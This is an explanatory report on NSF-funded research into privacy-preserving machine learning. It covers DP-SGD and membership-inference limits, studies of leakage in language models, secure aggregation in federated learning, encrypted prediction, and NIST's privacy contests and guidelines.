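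1. It clips each example's gradient. If the gradient g has a length ‖g‖ greater than a chosen cap C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖.
2. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise level that the developer chose.
3. It updates the parameters with the noisy result and adds the step's privacy loss to a running total. The developer stops training before the total ε exceeds the limit.

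As with capped incomes, no single example can then change the sum by more than C. The privacy guarantee also depends heavily on how the losses are added up. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε after 100 passes through the data, or 10,000 steps, with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 1/100,000. The best earlier general method gave 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26. The noise was the same in both cases, so their method proved a stronger guarantee for the same model.

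SaTC has funded several projects on privacy-preserving training. Raef Bassily received $500,060 to work on its theory, according to Ohio State University's *Bassily’s NSF CAREER award will enhance data privacy* (2022). NJIT's *CRII* record describes a project to concentrate noise on the most vulnerable parts of the learning process. An award that ended in 2025 examined whether privacy protection in machine learning is fair to different groups, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *SaTC* record.

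The guarantee translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Take any test for one person's record, and let S be the set of trained models for which the test's answer is "member". The true-positive rate is the probability that training with the record produces a model in S, and the false-positive rate is the same probability without the record. The definition of differential privacy, with its small allowed failure probability δ, then gives

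true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With δ = 0, the most that any test can achieve is:

| ε | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% of members | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | 30% |

At ε = 8 and a 1% false positive rate, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which provides no guarantee. Swapping the datasets with and without the record in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%, which provides almost none. An ε of 8 still offers some protection against an attacker who can tolerate only one false accusation in 10,000. These limits hold for any test, however much computing power the attacker has.

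The same inequality lets an auditor check a developer's claim. If a test catches 20% of members at 1% false positives, the true ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3, ignoring δ and sampling error. A developer who had claimed ε = 1 would have a mistake in the code or the proof. A test that catches few members proves much less, because a better one may exist. Jayaraman points out in his dissertation, *Analyzing the Leaky Cauldron*, that inference attacks give a lower bound on leakage, while differential privacy gives an upper bound.

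### The gap between the proof and the measurement

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, measured the gap between these two bounds. Two SaTC grants, 1717950 and 1915813, partly funded the work, with support from Intel and Amazon. They used two datasets with 100 classes each, CIFAR-100 (small images) and Purchase-100 (shopping records), and trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network on 10,000 records from each. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and compared four ways of adding up the privacy loss.

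They then ran the Shokri test and a simpler one from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), which flags a record when the model's error on it is below the average training error. They also tried to infer hidden attributes. They measured leakage in the membership tests as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 means no leakage and 1 means the test identifies every member and flags no non-members.

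The proven limit on this measure, e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 once ε is above about 0.7, and beyond that it rules out no level of leakage. The measured leakage was far below the limit. Even at ε = 1,000, it was about 0.1 or less for logistic regression on the images and up to 0.40 for the neural network. Noise that offered almost no formal protection still made the simpler test much less effective on the network. Without noise, the test correctly identified 7,716 of the network's 10,000 members with 94% precision. At ε = 1,000, it correctly flagged only 2,386 members in all five training runs, with 82% precision.

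Adding noise severely reduced accuracy. On the images, no version of the neural network learned anything useful until ε reached about 100. At that point the best versions still had 24% lower accuracy than the network without noise, which classified only 16.8% of new images correctly. On the shopping records, networks trained with the best accounting methods came close to the accuracy of the network without noise at ε = 1,000. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that "settings that provide strong privacy guarantees result in useless models".

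That conclusion holds for these experiments, but they were a hard case for DP-SGD because the training sets were small and the models were trained from scratch. With more data, the same noise can be spread over larger batches and does less damage. The low leakage is not very reassuring either, since both membership tests were weaker than LiRA, which appeared two years later. The authors expected attacks to improve. They also warned that better accounting can increase leakage in practice, because it lets developers add less noise for the same ε.

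### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

SaTC's largest award in this area went to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, whose main subject was not privacy. In 2018 NSF gave the center a Frontier grant of $9.98 million over five years, according to Penn State. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led it. The other members were Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri at UC San Diego, David Evans at Virginia, Somesh Jha at Wisconsin and Dawn Song at Berkeley. Penn State's own share was $2.95 million, according to Grantome.

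The award abstract in CPS-VO's *SaTC* record lists three research directions: inputs designed to fool a trained model, corrupted training data, and the abuse of advanced systems, including fake content and the theft of models. It does not list the privacy of people in the training data. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning reported more than 50 publications on a poster about its work, but as far as the award records show, only a small share concerned privacy. NSF lists *SoK* (2018), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, under the centre's lead award, but much of the work on it was probably done before the award began that year.

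Evans was a member of the centre, but his 2019 paper with Jayaraman acknowledges other SaTC grants, so it is not a result of the centre. The clearest privacy result that acknowledges the centre concerned language models and came after the five years had ended.

### Language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five membership tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the team knew which passages were in the training data. The centre's grant 1804603 supported the study, along with another NSF institute and the defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA.

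The team scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the best test reached 0.58 on Wikipedia articles and 0.56 on medical papers. Only computer code produced scores clearly above 0.6.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that developers usually train large language models for about one pass over an enormous collection of text, so each passage has little influence. In models that other researchers had trained for more passes, the tests worked better as the number of passes rose. The second is that text repeats itself, so a model can have already processed much of the wording of a passage that was not in its training data. In the average Wikipedia passage outside the training data, 32% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in that data, and for code the figure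 was 77%.

This overlap also casts doubt on earlier reports of success. Some researchers had taken members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. When Duan's team compared Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80, largely because the test was detecting newer subjects and vocabulary. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) also attributes apparent successes to flawed set-ups, but it shows that membership tests can work on language models when they combine evidence from many documents, which is more useful to a publisher with a large archive than to a person worried about one email.

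A model with a low score may still have revealed information about its training data. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the words in training passages with similar ones and applied a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members (passages from outside the training data). The simplest test flagged under 3% of the altered passages, although they still contained nearly all of the original information. Someone protecting a secret would care about the altered copy as much as the exact one.

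The five tests also used little compute, so a stronger one might still have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by applying LiRA to models of up to one billion parameters, training the shadow models on over 20 billion words and word fragments. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. They also found that its success had no simple relationship with other privacy measures.

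Extraction studies give a different picture of the risk because some passages occur many times in the training data. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, although the models they tested had not memorised most books. The average result over random passages can be close to chance even when a model reproduces particular texts at length.

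In September 2025, Google showed that private training was possible at a larger scale by releasing VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD at an ε of 2. Google detected no memorised training text in it, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. This is still a much better result than Jayaraman and Evans could get from 10,000 records. However, the guarantee covers one sequence of about a thousand words and word fragments, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many sequences.

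### Auditing models trained on tables

Award 2442825 pays Shagufta Mehnaz of Penn State to study what models trained on tables, with one row per person, leak about their data. Hospitals and lenders often train such models, but most of the attention goes to text and images. A copy of the National Science Foundation's *CAREER* record on the data site AI Analytics lists both SaTC and NSF's early-career programme as funders. It gives a term from 15 July 2025 to 30 June 2030 and an estimated total of $632,430, of which NSF had committed $379,224, or 60%. Penn State's *Q&A* with Mehnaz confirms the total. NSF also lists a separate project on auditing medical models, but it belongs to PDaSP, not SaTC.

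Mehnaz's project is about model inversion. The abstract on FindGrants describes an automated tool for comparing attackers with different knowledge and abilities, and a mathematical account of why some groups face a higher risk than others. The team also plans defences that focus on high-risk records, partly by applying differential privacy selectively. This could preserve more accuracy than adding the same noise for everyone, but the team will have to show that the selection does not reveal who is at risk.

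*Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (Kabir, Sultana and colleagues), from Mehnaz's group and a Purdue researcher, reports that a record's risk depends mainly on how the sensitive attribute is distributed among similar records, and little on the type of model or attack. Its estimator predicted which records were vulnerable with over 90% accuracy. The conference's page for the paper does not name a funder, so the paper is not evidence of what the award has produced.

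The finding also fits the doubt raised in the title of *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022). If nearly everyone with a similar record has the same diagnosis, an attacker could guess it from general statistics without using the model. To measure what the model adds, an auditor has to compare an attacker who can query the model with one who has the same background data but no access to it.

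## Learning without pooling the data, and the work with NIST

DP-SGD limits what a finished model can reveal, but its usual form requires one organisation to hold all the training records. Records are often split among several organisations. Ten hospitals, for example, may each have too few patients with a rare disease to train a useful model, and privacy law or caution may stop them from sharing patient files. Federated learning and cryptography let them train a model together without doing so. SaTC has funded some of this research, and companies and other parts of NSF have funded much of the rest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, has run contests and written guidance to bring the methods into use.

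### One round of federated learning

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, which may be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the new parameters, which the server averages to produce the model for the next round. A large deployment has 100,000 to 10 million clients, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

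The raw data stay with the clients, but the updates they send to the server can reveal the data. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk score by multiplying age and blood pressure by one weight each and adding a constant. If it trains on one patient to reduce the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the patient's value times a common factor, and the gradient for the constant is that factor. For a patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 150 and a factor of 0.4, the gradients are 24.8, 60 and 0.4. The server can divide the first two by the third to recover 62 and 150 exactly. Real updates combine many patients and many layers, so an attacker has to search for records that would have produced the update and may recover them only roughly.

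### Adding numbers that nobody can see

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average, and secure aggregation provides that sum while hiding the individual updates. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the protocol in 2017 that later systems build on, so credit for the basic method belongs to Google rather than SaTC.

Suppose three parties hold the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one party adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own.

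| Party | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20 (with B), +7 (with C) | 30 |
| B | 5 | −20 (with A), +41 (with C) | 26 |
| C | 9 | −7 (with A), −41 (with B) | 61 |
| Sum | 17 | 0 | 117, or 17 modulo 100 |

Each number sent is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing from it alone. With a real model, each pair shares a short secret and expands it into thousands of masks, one for each parameter.

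If C loses its connection before sending 61, the server's total is 30 + 26 = 56, but A's and B's values add up to only 8. The extra 48 is the sum of two masks, 7 and 41, which C's number would have cancelled. To allow for dropouts, each client splits its secret into pieces in advance and gives them to other clients. The server collects enough pieces to rebuild C's secret, uses it to work out the masks, and subtracts them.

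This creates a new problem if C was only slow. When its 61 arrives late, the server can add 48 and recover the 9. Each client therefore also adds a private mask. For any client, the others help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both. A dishonest server might try to remove both by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not, so protocols that guard against such a server have the clients check that they were all told the same thing.

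### What protection costs over a whole training run

The Google protocol and a faster successor from 2020 compute one sum at a time, and clients must repeat the setup for every round. In Flamingo, clients set up their secrets once. A small group of clients, the decryptors, then helps the server remove the masks in each round, and other clients take over from time to time. Everyone else sends one message per round and can then leave. This cuts the number of exchanges with the server from six to three.

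Flamingo assumes an attacker who controls the server and a fixed share of the clients, and who need not follow the protocol. If 5,000 clients take part, 20% drop out and the attacker controls another 20%, the attacker learns only a sum of updates from at least 3,000 clients. The guarantee fails if too many decryptors are corrupt or offline. Flamingo also does not stop clients from sending false updates to spoil the model.

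Ma and colleagues trained two image classifiers with 128 simulated clients:

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Update sent by each client per round | about 32 KB | about 2 MB |
| Running time compared with no protection | 1.4 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| Running time of the 2020 protocol compared with Flamingo's | 5.5 times as long | 4.8 times as long |
| Measurable loss of accuracy | none | none |

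The digit model took about 40 minutes to train, compared with roughly three and a half hours under the 2020 protocol. Total communication was about the same, so the time saved came from less waiting. The test ran on one server with simulated network delays, and real phones would be slower, but an overhead of 40% to 70% is still low enough for practical use.

The paper acknowledges NSF grant CNS-2045861, DARPA and JP Morgan. CPS-VO lists the grant, titled "Tools For Building Online Services That Hide Metadata", among many projects that are mostly from SaTC. SaTC therefore probably funded the grant, but some awards on the list appear to come from other programmes. The investigator's poster for NSF mentions work with a large financial company to deploy private aggregation at scale. A clearer case on the same list is "SaTC: EAGER: Trustworthy and Privacy-preserving Federated Learning", a pair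 of awards with SaTC in their title. EAGER is NSF's label for small exploratory grants.

### Why the sum still needs noise

Secure aggregation gives the server the same sum it would have computed without protection, so the finished model is the same and membership inference works on it just as well. The sum also leaks information in each round. In the example above, A and B could subtract their own 8 from the total of 17 and learn C's value. Larger groups make this harder, but Ma and colleagues cite an attack that recovered the proportions of labels in the clients' combined data. They also describe an attack in which the server sends clients different models, chosen so that everyone's updates cancel except one victim's. Clients can block it by making their masks depend on the model they received.

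Differential privacy limits these leaks by adding noise, and secure aggregation greatly reduces how much is needed. Suppose each client clips its update, and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of σ. With 1,000 clients, each can add noise with a standard deviation of only σ/√1,000, or about σ/32, because the variances add up and nobody sees an individual update. Without secure aggregation, a client that distrusts the server has to add the full σ to its own update, so the noise in the sum is √1,000 × σ, about 32 times as much as needed. When clients drop out, their noise is lost too, so the others have to add a little extra.

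### Computing on encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation can handle any calculation, not just the addition that secure aggregation allows, but it takes more computation. Suppose a hospital holds a measurement of 9 and a company holds a model weight of 4, and neither wants to reveal its number. The hospital encrypts the 9 with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and sends it to the company. The company multiplies the encrypted 9 by 4, subtracts a random number, such as 50, and sends the result back. The hospital decrypts it and gets −14, or 86 modulo 100. The company keeps the 50. The two shares add up to 136, or 36 modulo 100, which is the right answer, but neither side knows it. They can keep calculating with such shares and combine them only at the end.

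Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020) built *Delphi*, a prediction service along these lines. The user learns the prediction but not the model, and the company never sees the user's data. Delphi does the slow encrypted work on random numbers before the user has a question. Neural networks contain many steps that replace negative numbers with zero, and these need a slower kind of cryptography. Delphi can replace some of them with squaring, which is faster but may reduce accuracy, and a planning program searches for a good mix of the two.

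Delphi made predictions 22 times as fast as the best earlier system, counting only the time after the user's data arrived. Its security depends on both sides following the protocol, though they may try to learn from what they receive, so its guarantee is weaker than Flamingo's. NSF's repository credits *Delphi* to award 1730628, which came from NSF's Expeditions in Computing programme, not SaTC.

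Organisations can also train a model this way, by splitting every record into shares and computing each gradient on the shares. The extra work multiplies because training repeats the calculation thousands of times. If they then publish the model, it can leak as much as one trained on pooled data.

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one exchange between the user and the server. The user sends an encrypted question, the server computes the answer without decrypting anything, and the user decrypts the result. CKKS, a popular scheme for this, allows only addition, multiplication and shifting values along a list, so programmers have to approximate every other function with polynomials. Each encrypted number can also go through only so many multiplications in a row before the server must refresh it in a slow step called bootstrapping.

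The time and memory needed to run language models on encrypted text have fallen quickly. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text in 8.8 seconds. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, took 43 seconds just to process the prompt. That calculation would ordinarily need 112 terabytes of memory, and *Cerium* reduced this by a factor of over 100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a Llama-3-8B prompt to 25.3 seconds on eight H100 chips. On a single A100, an older chip, it ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system on the same type of chip.

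That makes encrypted prediction plausible for a short, valuable question, such as one about a medical record, but it is still far too slow for a chatbot. The 25 seconds cover a prompt of 130 tokens (words or parts of words) and end before the model has produced its answer, while one H100 can process the same prompt unencrypted in a fraction of a second. In the threat model of Jayashankar and colleagues, the server can also see how long the question is, and the user cannot check that it ran the right calculation. These two papers show the state of the technology, but they are not evidence of what SaTC has funded. The second comes from Shandong University and a laboratory in Jinan, China.

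### NIST's contests

NIST's contests gave every team the same task, which made results easier to compare than when teams test their methods on data and tasks of their own choosing, as they usually do. In 2018 NIST asked entrants to produce synthetic data under differential privacy. The winner was Ryan McKenna, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst working with Gerome Miklau of the Re[DP] project. His method added noise to counts for small groups of columns, such as age by occupation, then fitted a statistical model to the noisy counts and drew artificial records from it. The Re[DP] poster in CPS-VO lists the winning solution among the project's open-source code, so SaTC can fairly be credited with part of the research behind the entry.

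A later set of contests dealt with federated learning. The British and American governments announced them at a summit in December 2021, according to *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce*, and named the final winners at the second summit in March 2023. NIST and NSF sponsored the American side in coordination with the White House science office, according to NIST's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*. NIST said the two countries offered a combined $1.6 million in prizes. The announcements credit NSF as a whole, so the prizes do not count as SaTC money.

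In the first phase, teams wrote papers describing what they would build. Twelve of 76 entries won a total of $157,000, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* describes the rest of the U.S. competition, which had $675,000 in prizes. Teams had to turn their plans into working code, either to spot suspicious payments when a messaging network holds the transactions and the banks hold the account details, or to predict who would catch a disease in a simulated Virginia of over seven million people. Judges scored privacy, accuracy, speed and ease of use, among other things. Rival "red teams" then had two and a half weeks to try to break the privacy of the finalists' code.

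| Place | Financial crime | Pandemic forecasting | Red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Scarlet Pets (Rutgers) | puffle (Carnegie Mellon) | ETH SRI |
| 2nd | PPMLHuskies (Washington Tacoma, Delft, Brasília) | MusCAT | Entmoot |
| 3rd | ILLIDAN Lab (Michigan State, Calgary) | ZS_RDE_AI | Blackbird Labs |

Scarlet Pets and puffle each won $100,000. Jacob (2023) reports in *Irish tech company Trūata wins first place at the international Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Trūata, an Irish company, won a first prize of £40,000 for red-teaming. This prize was evidently on the British side.

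All the top American teams used differential privacy, and most combined it with cryptography. Visa Research, which received a $10,000 special prize, combined the two. In its design, the bank contributes only a flag marking an account as normal or abnormal. The messaging network computes one model update for each possibility. A multi-party computation then selects the correct update without revealing the flag to the network, and a third party adds noise to protect the result.

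Scarlet Pets reported no significant loss of accuracy compared with pooling the data. This is encouraging, but both tasks used artificial data, and a real bank would also have to deal with messy records, legal requirements and competitors it does not trust. NIST continued its practical work, and by January 2025 it had finished a series of articles on private federated learning and opened a testbed for privacy technology (NIST, 2025).

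### PDaSP and the move into practice

NSF set up *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)* in 2024 to bring such methods into use, with Intel, VMware, NIST and the Federal Highway Administration as partners. Projects on usable tools and testbeds can receive $500,000 to $1.5 million over up to three years.

Biometric Update reported in *US science foundation to award $23M for ‘privacy-preserving’ tech* that NSF had expected to make 26 awards worth $23 million. NSF announced a first round of $10.4 million over three years for ten teams, with Broadcom, VMware's new owner, now among the partners. ISI's list of PDaSP awards, *Projects*, includes work on secure computation by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Emma Dauterman at MIT, and a University of Illinois project that uses multi-party computation to detect network intrusions.

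PDaSP funding is separate from SaTC funding. For example, NSF's record of a project on sharing transport data, which runs from October 2025 to September 2028, lists all $272,000 under PDaSP. The two programmes are easy to confuse because NSF's slides for applicants list SaTC among the units behind PDaSP.

### Judging a claim of differential privacy

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how buyers of privacy software, such as hospitals, can examine sellers' claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy cannot support that promise because it limits the risk of re-identification without removing it. NIST published a draft in December 2023, after a presidential order on AI called for the guidelines, and the final version, SP 800-226, on 6 March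 2025.

Near and colleagues arrange the things to check in a pyramid, with each level depending on those below it. The top contains ε and the unit of privacy, meaning whose or what data the guarantee applies to. The middle contains the algorithm and the code that implements it, and the bottom contains the security of the raw data and how the organisation collected it. A small ε gives little protection if the code has a bug or any employee can open the raw data.

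The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in applying the theory. It is easy, for example, to get the unit of privacy wrong by confusing a guarantee for each transaction with one for each customer. If a bank's software guarantees ε = 0.1 per transaction, the guarantee for a customer with 100 transactions can weaken to ε = 10. A buyer who looked only at ε would choose this software over a product offering ε = 1 per customer, even though it can give that customer weaker protection. Other hazards come from the software, such as the rounding errors that Balcer and Vadhan studied under the Harvard award.

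The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on added noise, DAO 216-26, covers only statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It does not withdraw the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* issued by NIST, which is part of the same department. The 2023 draft of the guidelines is marked "withdrawn" only because the final version replaced it. Hospitals and state agencies can still follow the Department's advice on using differential privacy well, but the Census Bureau may not use it for new statistics.
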